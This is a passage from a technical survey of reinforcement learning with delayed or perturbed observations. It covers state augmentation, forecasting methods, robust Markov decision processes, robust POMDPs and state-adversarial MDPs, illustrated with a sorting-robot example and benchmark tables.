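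Later papers often leave out the conditions on the 2003 result. Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it assumes an unlimited horizon and rewards that arrive later than the states or actions do. They prove a stronger version for any horizon, but it restricts how the process starts. When actions are late, other actions must fill the queue before the robot's first decision takes effect, and the same policy must choose them from the same initial information. Under these conditions the two delays also add up, so reports two steps late and actions three steps late amount to reports five steps late.

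Equivalent problems can still differ in how hard they are to learn. With late actions, the reward that arrives just after a decision comes from one made $k$ steps earlier, and a standard algorithm credits the wrong decision. Sintes and colleagues correct this by storing each decision until its reward arrives. They also trained walking robots to carry out a joint task with late reports. The same policies worked with late actions without retraining, so an engineer can train on whichever version is easier.

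### Keeping the policy small

The simplest response to the exponential growth is to give the policy only the delayed state, but this usually works badly. López and Cruz (2026), in *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, tested it on eight simulated control tasks with delays of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. One of the algorithms they tested was SAC (soft actor-critic), which trains a policy (the "actor") alongside a network that estimates Q-values (the "critic"). SAC did well without delay, but its returns dropped sharply with a delay of only four steps.

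López and Cruz improve on this by changing only the critic. Since the critic is not needed after training, they can train it on the true state once the late reports arrive, while the actor still receives the delayed state. They score each method across all delays on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 would match the best single episode at every delay. The change raised SAC's score from 0.18 to 0.63 on a pendulum task and from 0.03 to 0.24 on HalfCheetah, but it did not help on Hopper, and the method also performed poorly with a delay of 16 steps. Training requires a fixed delay so that each action can be matched with the right state. Because the resulting policy lacks the record of recent actions, it is not guaranteed to be close to the best policy with an augmented state.

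A recurrent network can learn to summarize past actions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) notes that the engineer then doesn't have to choose how many actions to store. However, training becomes harder as the delay grows, because the network has to connect rewards with events further in the past.

### Forecasting the present state

Another option is to predict the present state from the augmented state and give the prediction to an ordinary policy. The policy's input then stays the same size whatever the delay. Usually, a model predicts one step ahead, takes its own prediction as the next input, and repeats this $d$ times, so errors in earlier predictions carry over into later ones.

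*Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) gives a bound on the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error of a one-step prediction, and let $L$ be the most by which one step can magnify a difference between two states. The error after $d$ steps is then at most

$$\frac{L^d-1}{L-1}\,\epsilon$$

With $L=1.2$, this is about 16 times the one-step error at a delay of 8 steps and about 1,700 times at 32. The paper's method, DFBT, avoids feeding predictions back in. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, receives the last observed state and the subsequent actions and rewards, and predicts all the missing states at once. The corresponding bound contains only the error of these direct predictions. But the proof only assumes a limit on that error, and predicting 128 steps ahead could be inaccurate for other reasons. Experiments are therefore needed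 to show whether direct prediction is better.

It did better in the experiments when delays were long. The scores below are for three simulated robots, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and SAC without delay scores 1. Two of the strongest methods that give the policy an augmented state are BPQL, which trains its critic on the original states, and ADRL, which uses a task with a shorter delay to help learn the task with the longer delay. DATS predicts step by step.

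| Robot | Delay in steps | BPQL | ADRL | DATS | DFBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| HalfCheetah | 32 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | 128 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Hopper | 8 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Hopper | 32 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Hopper | 128 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Walker2d | 8 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
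| Walker2d | 32 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Walker2d | 128 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

When the delay is 8 steps, the augmented state is still small enough to learn from, and both methods that use it match or beat DFBT on most robots, but at 128 steps both fail almost completely. DFBT also led on nearly every test with random delays. On Hopper with delays of 1 to 8 steps, for example, it scored 0.86 and BPQL scored 0.20.

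DFBT needs to learn its forecasts from recordings made without delay. When it learned them during delayed practice instead, it scored only about 0.1 on all three robots at a delay of 32 steps. DFBT also assumes that recent rewards are available without delay, which can make the task easier. If the sorting robot saw its rewards at once, it could tell from each one which side the part had just been on, and a three-step delay would hurt its performance no more than a one-step delay.

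### Merging equivalent augmented states

Many augmented states lead to the same belief about the present state. In the sorting example, all 16 reduce to two, because the presses do not move the part and only the last reading matters. *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) merges augmented states that lead to the same belief. It also delays the rewards along with the states, so that the rewards cannot reveal the present state.

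If the dynamics are deterministic, each augmented state leads to exactly one present state. Merging the augmented states that lead to the same present state leaves at most $|S|$ states, however long the delay, and the best policy for the merged problem is also the best for the delayed one. Q-learning then needs an amount of experience of the same order as without delay.

When the dynamics are random, two augmented states can give the same belief and still differ in value. Suppose reports arrive two steps late and a robot kicks a ball that is equally likely to roll left or right. The next report will show where the ball went if the robot kicked two steps ago and then waited, but it will show the ball before the kick if the robot waited and then kicked. The belief about the ball's present position is the same either way, but the robot that kicked first will find out sooner where the ball is.

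Lee and colleagues therefore merge states with merely similar beliefs and bound the resulting loss in value. For $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is $20C_1+90C_2$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the largest errors that merging introduces into the rewards and the transition probabilities. With an error of 0.1 in the transition probabilities alone, the bound is already 9, while the maximum return is 10, so it has little practical use unless the merged states are almost identical.

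For robots with continuous states, the practical method, D²HPG, treats the dynamics as deterministic. Once the late reports arrive, it reconstructs the sequence of states and actions as it would have looked without the delay, and trains an ordinary policy and critic on it. A second policy, which receives the augmented state, learns to choose the same actions, with help from BPQL. The table gives average returns over a million steps of training, so faster learning also raises the figures. SAC without delay averaged 8,608 on HalfCheetah and 2,435 on Hopper.

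| Method | HalfCheetah, delay 5 | Delay 10 | Delay 20 | Hopper, delay 5 | Delay 10 | Delay 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, ignoring the delay | −276 | −281 | −262 | 89 | 40 | 28 |
| SAC, augmented state | 2,131 | 946 | 111 | 2,231 | 1,003 | 299 |
| SAC, step-by-step prediction | 1,753 | 555 | 553 | 1,537 | 1,403 | 596 |
| BPQL | 5,216 | 4,267 | 2,861 | 2,136 | 2,045 | 1,527 |
| D²HPG | 5,226 | 4,551 | 4,089 | 2,510 | 2,375 | 1,819 |

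The second row shows how quickly the theoretically exact approach fails when a network has to learn over the full augmented state. D²HPG had the highest return on all six robots at a delay of 20, though another method, VDPO, beat it on two robots at shorter delays. D²HPG assumes a fixed delay and deterministic dynamics. To test the second assumption, Lee and colleagues added random errors to the actions at a delay of 10. When the errors had a standard deviation of up to 5% of the largest action, D²HPG kept at least 90% of its return on each of five robots. At 10%, it kept between 65% and 84%, and lost proportionally more than BPQL on three of the five.

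### Random delays

On a real network, some reports take longer than others. The augmented state still works if reports arrive in order, but its list of actions varies in length. The augmented state must also include the time since the last report arrived, as in the analysis by Chen, Meng and colleagues, because a long wait can change how likely the next report is to arrive soon.

A simpler solution is to make every report equally late. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, hold each report until the maximum delay has passed, then give it to the policy. If no report takes longer than $d_{\max}$ steps, the policy faces a constant delay of $d_{\max}$, and any method for constant delays works unchanged. The robot needs to know the maximum delay and the order in which the states occurred, but not the distribution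 of the delays.

The experimental results are consistent with the proof. With random delays of up to 10 steps, BPQL with this rule averaged 2,821 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 2,892 for ordinary BPQL at a constant delay of 10. With 20 steps instead of 10, the averages were 1,144 and 1,198. The length of a step varies between tasks, so a delay of 20 steps is one second for HalfCheetah but 0.16 seconds for Hopper.

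Holding every reading until the longest possible delay has passed makes the robot ignore fresh information. Suppose each of the sorting robot's readings takes one, two or three steps to arrive, with equal probability. The robot is right 83% of the time if it always follows the most recent reading, but 76% of the time if it holds every reading for three steps. The loss is larger when long delays are rare, because one slow message in a thousand means the robot must hold all the others just as long.

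### Reports that arrive out of order

When each report gives the complete state, the robot can discard an old report that arrives after a newer one. When each report gives only part of the state, the robot can't discard the old one, because it may contain information the newer one lacks. For example, a single camera image doesn't show how fast an object is moving, but the robot may be able to estimate the speed by comparing the late image with the newer one.

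Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, handle this with a world model. Their robot stores its belief from just before the earliest missing report, along with all the later reports it has received. When a late report arrives, the robot works forward from the stored belief to the present. At each step, it updates the belief with the report if it has one and otherwise uses the model's prediction. Adding the late report to the current belief would not always work. For example, if the robot has to know whether a light has flashed an odd or even number of times, one missing report makes both answers equally likely, and the late report helps only if the robot still has the count from the others.

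The method, DA-Dreamer, needs a time stamp on every report and a limit on the delay, but not advance knowledge of how late the next report will be. Karamzade and colleagues tested it on four robot-arm tasks with camera images, allowing 50 steps per attempt. With delays of about 20 steps, it pressed a button behind a wall in 91% of attempts, while a policy that used only the latest image succeeded in 12%. On a task that involved sliding a plate, the figures were 45% and 5%. But with delays of at most 5 steps, the simpler policy did slightly better at pressing the button, succeeding in 99% of attempts compared with 90% for DA-Dreamer. A robot that stood still until each report arrived failed completely on both tasks.

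On six simulated robots that receive complete states, the results were more mixed. With delays of 0 to 20 steps, DA-Dreamer averaged 856 on the humanoid, against 546 for the best competing method, but only 2,959 on HalfCheetah, where a competitor reached 4,243. It also performed well when delays differed from those in training. After training on delays of 0 to 20 steps, it did much better when all delays were at most 10 steps and only slightly worse when all were at least 10. Its weakness is again that it predicts one step at a time, so errors accumulate over each gap in the reports and the computation grows with the maximum delay.

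### When the dynamics are uncertain

All of these methods depend on how the environment behaved in training, even those that don't learn an explicit model of it. A sorting robot that gets delayed reports has to rely on the part staying where it was last reported, while a robot without delay can press the side where the part is now, however often the part switches sides.

Suppose the engineer knows only that the part stays put at each step with a probability between 0.7 and 0.95. A policy that follows a one-step-old reading is then guaranteed to be right only 70% of the time, instead of 90%. In the worst case, each step multiplies the gap between the two sides' probabilities by 0.4 instead of 0.8, so the guarantee for a three-step-old reading is $(1+0.4^3)/2$, or 53%, barely better than chance. Delay turns uncertainty about the dynamics into uncertainty about the state, and a longer delay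 magnifies it. The augmented state does not reduce this uncertainty. The engineer can measure the switching rate more precisely, or choose a policy by its performance under the worst dynamics in the range, as in a robust Markov decision process.

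## Planning for the worst dynamics with robust Markov decision processes

To get a range such as 0.7 to 0.95 for the chance that the sorting part stays put, an engineer typically counts how often it stayed in a limited number of trials. More trials narrow the range but never reduce it to a single number. Engineers nevertheless often plan with their best estimate as if it were exact. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, objected that the best policy for an estimated model can do badly when the true probabilities are slightly different. They proposed keeping every model that fits the data reasonably well, and choosing the policy with the highest return under the worst of them:

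$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J(\pi,P)$$

Here $J(\pi,P)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ when the transition probabilities are $P$, and $\mathcal P$ is the uncertainty set. A decision problem with this goal is a robust Markov decision process. The idea dates from the 1970s, but the early versions were hard to compute and produced very cautious policies (Ou and Bi, 2024, *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*). The two proposals, published in journals in 2005, reduced the computation needed for robust planning to almost that of ordinary planning.

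### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the value of a state under the best policy equals the expected reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation. The robust version adds a minimum over the models:

$$V(s)=\max_a\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

The set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ contains the possible probability distributions of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. Papers often describe the minimum as the move of an imaginary opponent called nature, which picks the worst distribution for the robot.

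To solve the equation, a planner puts any guess for $V$ into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats. Iyengar proved that this converges. Suppose two guesses $U$ and $V$ differ by at most $\delta$ in any state. For a fixed action and a fixed $p$, the right-hand sides differ by at most $\gamma\delta$, because an average of differences cannot exceed the largest of them. Taking the minimum over $p$ and then the maximum over $a$ cannot widen this gap. If $\mathcal L$ stands for one round of the calculation, then

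$$\max_s|\mathcal LU(s)-\mathcal LV(s)|\le\gamma\max_s|U(s)-V(s)|$$

Each round leaves the true solution unchanged, so it multiplies the distance between the guess and the solution by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$, that distance falls below 1% of its original size within 44 rounds.

In every round, the planner has to find the worst distribution for each state and action. Suilen, Badings and colleagues, in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey, give a simple recipe for sets that limit the total change in the probabilities: take as much probability as the set allows from the best next states and give it to the worst. For example, suppose an action leads to states worth 10, 4 and 0 with estimated probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected value is 7.2. If 0.2 of the probability is free to move, nature shifts it from the first state to the last, and the expected value falls to

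$$0.4\times10+0.3\times4+0.3\times0=5.2$$

A second action always leads to a state worth 6. It looks worse than the first action according to the estimate, but its worst case is better, so the robust planner chooses it.

### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation minimises separately for each state and action. That gives the right answer only if nature's choice for one state and action places no limit on its choice for another, a condition called $(s,a)$-rectangularity:

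$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P(s,a)$$

Under this condition, some best policy needs neither memory nor randomness.

A weaker condition, $s$-rectangularity, lets nature choose separately for each state but allows its choices for different actions in that state to be linked. Nature must also choose before it knows the robot's action, so the robot can gain by acting at random. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, one action earns 50 with probability $x$ and 100 otherwise, the other has these payoffs swapped, and nature may choose any $x$ from 0.1 to 0.9. If the robot always takes the same action, nature can hold it to an average of $0.9\times50+0.1\times100=55$, but if it chooses by tossing a coin, it averages 75 whatever $x$ is.

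Memory can help too. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describe a robot with two actions, one leading to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with no reward. From either state, the robot returns to the start. Nature decides once, at the beginning, which action is good. Without memory, the robot can do no better than toss a coin each time, for a worst-case return of about 2.4 with $\gamma=0.9$. With memory, it tosses a coin once, sees where it ends up, and takes the good action from then on, for a return of about 4.3. This works because the set contains only two models. If nature could also choose a mixture in which each action succeeds half the time, the first result would not help predict the next.

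A set that contains all mixtures of its members is convex. For convex sets, Suilen and colleagues summarise the situation as follows, crediting the results to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem:

| Nature chooses separately for | Best policy | Computing one policy's worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Each state and action | No memory, no randomness | Polynomial time |
| Each state | No memory, may need randomness | Polynomial time |
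| Neither (choices linked across states) | May need memory and randomness | NP-hard |

Grand-Clément gives a short proof of the last entry. A traveller moves between $n$ towns joined by one-way roads and earns 1 on each visit to the home town. The traveller makes no decisions. Nature sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities must add up to 1 over the roads out of each town and also over the roads into it. Nature lowers the return by keeping the traveller away from home, but the condition on incoming roads limits the average time between visits to $n$ steps. Because of discounting, irregular visits are worth more than regular ones with the same average gap, so nature can reach the lowest conceivable return, $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, only by bringing the traveller home exactly every $n$ steps. This requires a round trip through every town, and deciding whether the roads allow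 one is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-complete.

The condition on incoming roads makes the problem hard because it stops nature from choosing the roads out of each town independently. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating a policy's worst-case return is NP-hard for general sets.

### Fitting the set to data

If the true model lies in $\mathcal P$, the policy's actual return is at least its worst-case return over $\mathcal P$. This lower bound therefore holds with at least the probability that $\mathcal P$ contains the true model. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010) build $\mathcal P$ from a record of past behaviour so that this probability is at least $1-\beta$, where the engineer chooses $\beta$.

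Iyengar's method starts from the observed frequencies. If the robot took action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $n$ times, let $\hat p(s')$ be the fraction of times that $s'$ came next. The set contains every distribution close enough to $\hat p$ in relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}\le t$$

For large samples, a standard statistical result gives the radius $t$ needed for any confidence level. With three possible next states and 95% confidence, $t$ is about $3/n$.

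The worst distribution in this set is the estimated one with each probability multiplied by $e^{-v/\lambda}$, where $v$ is the value of that next state, and the results rescaled to add up to 1. The planner only has to search for one number, the $\lambda$ that uses up the allowed divergence. In the example with values 10, 4 and 0, if the estimates come from 100 observations, the worst expected value is about 6.3, compared with the estimate of 7.2. With 1,000 observations, it is about 6.9, so ten times as much data cuts the safety margin to about a third.

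Because the search is quick, Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost". They advise against the simpler approach of giving each transition probability its own range, arguing that such ranges can describe statistical errors very poorly and lead to very conservative policies.

The guarantee concerns the whole model, so the confidence level has to apply to all the uncertainty sets together. If an engineer fits 100 separate sets, each with 95% confidence and from independent data, the chance that all of them contain the truth is about 0.6%. Each set therefore has to be wider than it would be if it were the only one. The data must also come from the conditions in which the robot will work. A set fitted on a dry floor may not contain the dynamics on a wet floor, however many observations it uses.

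The statistical analysis treats the transition probabilities as fixed but unknown, while the robust Bellman equation lets nature choose new ones at every visit to a state. Iyengar showed that this difference does not matter for a policy that follows the same rule at every step, because nature's worst choice is then also the same every time. A policy with memory could do better against fixed probabilities by learning them as it goes, but robust planning does not account for this.

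### Too much caution

Critics of robust Markov decision processes mostly object to rectangularity. Suppose a drone flies out and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. A headwind on the way out becomes a tailwind on the way home, but a rectangular set allows a headwind on both legs, so the planner may reject a trip that the drone could complete in any steady wind. The same problem arises whenever one unknown cause, such as the weather or a worn motor, affects many states. The guarantee is still valid, but it also covers combinations of errors that cannot happen.

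The $s$-rectangular sets are usually less conservative, as Ou and Bi note, because nature has to commit itself before the robot acts. However, they still let it choose independently in different states. An $r$-rectangular set instead builds all the transition probabilities from $r$ shared factors:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\phi_i(s,a)\,w_i(s')$$

The weights $\phi_i$ are known, and nature chooses each factor $w_i$ separately. Each choice then affects every state that uses the factor, and a planner can still compute a policy's worst-case return efficiently. But *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) reports that only the two older kinds of rectangular set are compatible with dynamic programming in general. Non-rectangular sets that are compatible in special cases do not give a genuinely different assessment of a policy's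 performance. An engineer who wants to model the steady wind exactly may therefore have to give up the quick algorithm.

Another response is to use information about which models are more likely. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) replaces the single set with several nested ones, each with its own confidence level, so that the planner need not treat a barely plausible model like a probable one. Suilen and colleagues describe a further option for when the engineer has a probability distribution over the models. With historical weather data, for example, the engineer can look for a policy that works in 99% of conditions, though it may fail in the other 1%. This guarantee is weaker but often more useful, since a single freak storm in the set could otherwise keep the drone on the ground permanently.

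### Robust dynamics with neural networks

A robot with continuous states has too many for a planner to treat each one separately. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) approximates the relative-entropy version while training a policy with PPO. Its method, RAPO, trains a second network to predict $1/\lambda$ for the current situation, so that the training targets give more weight to bad next states. RAPO also keeps a collection of simulators with different physical parameters and draws more often from those in which the current policy does worst.

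The experiments used a simulated drone that carries a load on a flexible cable. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. In the harder test, the load weighed 0.5 kg, the cable was 1 m long, and random forces could be twice as strong. The table gives the average distance between the load and its intended path. PPO-DR is PPO with randomly varied physical parameters, EPOpt concentrates on the worst outcomes, and RARL trains against a second network that disturbs the drone.

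| Method | Crashes in harder test | Error in harder test (cm) | Error in training conditions (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| PPO-DR | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO lost almost no performance in ordinary conditions. The errors include only flights that did not crash, so they probably understate its advantage. However, the heavier load and longer cable were outside the range used in training, where the theory's worst-case guarantee does not apply. The result is good evidence that RAPO generalises, at least on this task, but it is not a test of that guarantee.

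Broader comparisons show smaller gains. In their *RobustRLlib* benchmark, Chen and colleagues compared 14 robust methods with 6 standard ones in 220 test settings, which covered errors in the reports and actions as well as in the dynamics. On a scale that sets fixed reference returns for each task at 0 and 100, the robust methods led by an average of 10.3 points under the mildest changes and 5.1 under the most severe. Both groups did worse as the changes grew.

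When only the dynamics changed, the best method was SAC trained with randomly varied physical parameters. This method maximises the average return over many models and never computes a worst case. It may have done best partly because SAC is a strong algorithm, but the result shows that training on a good range of models can matter more than taking the minimum over them.

A policy can also earn a high return while behaving unsafely. In a drawer-handling task, PPO trained with random physical parameters matched the 99.6% performance of SPiDR, a method that penalises actions whose safety is uncertain. SPiDR stayed within the limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes, while the PPO policy never did.

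### The sorting robot with uncertain dynamics

In the sorting example, let $p$ be the probability that the part stays put. If the reports are correct and the robot presses the reported side, the robust Bellman equation for a part on the left is

$$V(L)=1+0.9\min_p\left[p\,V(L)+(1-p)\,V(R)\right]$$

and the one for $R$ has the same form. The solution is $V(L)=V(R)=10$, whatever range of $p$ the set allows. The part may switch at every step or never, and the robot still earns 1 a step. By this standard, no policy could be more robust. Yet if every report names the wrong side, the same policy earns 0, because the set covers only what happens after a press, not a false report that causes the wrong press.

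Kim and Sreenath, whose drone also has noisy simulated sensors, likewise note that sensor noise is closer to partial observability than to the uncertainty in a robust Markov decision process. An engineer who is unsure of both the dynamics and the sensor therefore needs a model that includes the sensor.

### When the sensor model is uncertain too

A robust partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) puts the sensor's error probabilities $O(x\mid s)$ into an uncertainty set along with the transition probabilities. In *Ambiguous Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Saghafian identifies the difficulty of determining the transition probabilities and the amount of computation as the two main barriers to using ordinary POMDPs.

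With an uncertain model, the robot no longer has a single belief. Suppose the sorting sensor's error rate is known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.3, and the staying probability between 0.7 and 0.95. After a first reading of $L$, the probability that the part is on the left could be anything from 0.7 to 0.9. A robot that follows the latest reading is still guaranteed to be right at least 70% of the time. If the range included an error rate of 0.5, the readings might carry no information, and no policy could guarantee being right more than half the time.

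It now matters whether nature can change its choice between steps. Suppose the sorting robot reads $L$ and then $R$. If the sensor has one fixed error rate in the range, the probability of $L$ lies between 0.18 and 0.48, so the robot should press $r$. If the error rate can change, for example from 0.1 for the first reading to 0.3 for the second, the probability of $L$ could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.72, and the robot can no longer tell from the readings alone which button is better.

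Suilen and colleagues report that, in general, the best worst-case return also depends on which of these assumptions the engineer makes, even with $(s,a)$-rectangular sets. It can also depend on whether nature sees the robot's last action. They point out that papers often leave such assumptions unstated, so two papers may give different answers to what looks like the same problem.

The sensor model does not need its own uncertainty set, because an engineer can include the latest report in the state. The state is then a pair $(s,x)$, of which the robot sees only $x$, and the chance of a wrong report becomes a transition probability. Suilen and colleagues describe such a conversion, which enlarges the state space but lets researchers concentrate on uncertain transitions.

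Even after the conversion, the robust problem is at least as hard to solve as an ordinary POMDP, which is the special case where the set contains a single model. Existing methods use approximations, such as robust value iteration, convex optimisation and recurrent networks trained against bad models. If the set also allows any report in $B(s)$, and nature can choose a new one at every step, nature has the same freedom as an attacker who alters the reports. The planner then has to solve a game against an opponent while keeping track of what the robot does not know.

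## Making the policy insensitive to small errors in the report

A false report does harm only by changing what the robot does, so an engineer can limit the harm by training a policy that chooses nearly the same action for every report in $B(s)$. If a car's steering angle barely changes when its GPS position shifts by a metre, an attacker who can shift the position that far gains little. Unlike the coin-tossing robot, such a policy still uses its reports. Zhang and colleagues worked out the theory behind this approach, and later training methods build on it.

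### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

At each step of a state-adversarial Markov decision process, the attacker sees the true state $s$ and sends a report $\hat s$ from $B(s)$. The robot draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)$, while the reward and the next state depend on $s$ and the action. If the policy is fixed and memoryless, its value under the worst attacker satisfies

$$\tilde V^\pi(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V^\pi(s')\right]$$

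The attacker works out how the robot would respond to each permitted report and sends the one with the worst expected result. A planner can solve this equation, like the robust Bellman equation, by repeated substitution, and in both cases each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$.

Zhang and colleagues also show that an attacker of a fixed memoryless policy faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its states are the true states, its actions are the permitted reports, and its reward is the negative of the robot's reward. Such a process has a best policy that needs neither memory nor randomness, so the most damaging attacker doesn't need them either.

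Suppose the robot in the sorting example presses the reported side and the attacker can send any report. When the part is on the left, a correct report gives a value of $1+0.9\tilde V$ and a false one gives $0.9\tilde V$. The attacker always sends the false report, so $\tilde V=0.9\tilde V$, whose only solution is $\tilde V=0$.

### No memoryless policy is best from every start

Evaluating a given policy is therefore easy, but finding the best one is harder. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy has the highest value from every state. But Zhang and colleagues prove that in some state-adversarial problems, every deterministic policy does worse than a certain randomised policy from at least one state. They also prove that in some of these problems, no memoryless policy, deterministic or randomised, is best from every state.

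The sorting example shows both. These are the worst-case values of four robots when the attacker may send any report:

| Robot | Part starts on the left | Part starts on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Always presses $l$ | 6.79 | 3.21 |
| Always presses $r$ | 3.21 | 6.79 |
| Tosses a coin | 5 | 5 |
| Presses the reported side | 0 | 0 |

The robot that always presses $l$ does better when the part starts on the left because the part tends to stay there for a while. The only other deterministic memoryless robot presses the side opposite the report, and it also earns 0. So, unlike the coin, no deterministic robot earns 5 from both starts.

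No memoryless robot is best from both starts. Such a robot presses $l$ with one probability after a report of $L$ and possibly another after a report of $R$. When the part is on the left, the attacker sends whichever report makes $l$ less likely, and when it is on the right, whichever makes $l$ more likely, so the robot only loses by letting the two probabilities differ. If both equal $q$, its values are $3.21+3.57q$ from the left and $6.79-3.57q$ from the right. These add up to 10 for every $q$, so raising one lowers the other, and no memoryless robot can get 6.79 from both.

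Zhang and colleagues use a three-state example in which actions also move the robot. With $\gamma=0.99$, the best ordinary policy earns 100 from every state when reports are correct and 0 under attack. Choosing at random earns 50. Always taking the first action earns 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third, where the robot gets stuck. To escape the third state, a policy must sometimes take the second action when it receives that state's report. The attacker can then send the same report in the other two states, where the second action reduces the reward.

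*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) calls this the potential absence of an optimal robust policy, though some researchers argue that one usually exists in practice. The result is also less drastic if the engineer knows how likely each starting state is. In a finite problem, some memoryless policy then has the highest worst-case return on average over the starting states. But dynamic programming can no longer find that policy, because it improves the action in each state separately. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for another definition of "optimal" or allowing policies that use past reports.

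### Why robust planning does not solve it

The worst-attacker equation looks so much like the robust Bellman equation that an engineer might hope to reuse the robust algorithms. For a fixed policy this works. By choosing a report in state $s$, the attacker chooses one of the distributions

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,P(\cdot\mid s,a),\qquad\hat s\in B(s)$$

for the next state, and its choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. These distributions contain $\pi$, however, so the set changes whenever the planner changes the policy. If the policy ignores its reports, the set has only one member. In a robust Markov decision process, the engineer fixes the set before planning starts.

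A robust planner also chooses an action for each true state, because the robot can see which state it is in. Here the planner chooses an action for each report, and several true states may produce the same report. The sorting robot must respond to a report of $L$ in the same way whether the part is on the left or the attacker is lying. The robust equation allows a different action in each case, so it would assign a value of 10 to a robot that can guarantee only 5 from both starts.

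### How much an attacker can gain

Since the best policy is hard to compute and may not exist, Zhang and colleagues look for a quantity that training can reduce. They use the total variation distance between two action distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no action in common. For each true state, let

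$$\mathrm{TV}_{\max}(s)=\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

be the largest change in the action distribution that a permitted report can cause. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), a study of robustness in networks with some of their weights removed, still uses this measure. If $\nu^*$ is the worst attacker, the gap between nominal and worst-case return satisfies

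$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\nu^*})\le\frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}_{\max}(s)\big]$$

Here $\max|R|$ is the largest absolute reward, and $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states the policy visits when its reports are correct, with later steps discounted.

This is the version that Andam and colleagues published in 2026. The bound adds up two kinds of loss. A changed action can lower the reward at that step, which contributes at most $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)$ times the average change. It can also lead to worse states later, which contributes at most $2\gamma\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average change. The 2020 proof left the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ out of the first part, in effect counting the immediate loss at one step instead of at all of them. Its constant was

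$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|$$

For rewards of size at most 1, this constant is 182 at $\gamma=0.9$, but the correct value is 200. At $\gamma=0.99$, it is 19,802 and the correct value is 20,000.

The difference is small, but the old formula can give a bound that is lower than the actual loss. Suppose a walking robot receives a reward of 1 per step while it is upright and −1 per step from the moment it falls. With correct reports it never falls, and its return is 10 at $\gamma=0.9$. The worst report makes it fall with probability 0.001 at each step, which lowers the return by 0.198. The old formula gives a bound of 0.182, which is too low, and the corrected one gives 0.200.

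The corrected bound is nearly exact for the walking robot because one wrong action ruins every later step, but it is very loose in other problems. Suppose the sorting robot presses the reported side with probability $0.5+\delta$. Its return is $5+10\delta$ with correct reports and $5-10\delta$ with flipped reports, so the true gap is $20\delta$. A flipped report changes the action distribution by $2\delta$, so the bound is $200\times2\delta=400\delta$, or twenty times the true gap. A factor of ten arises because the formula allows for actions that lead to worse states, though presses never do. The other factor of two arises because the formula allows for rewards from −1 to 1, while the robot's rewards range only from 0 to 1.

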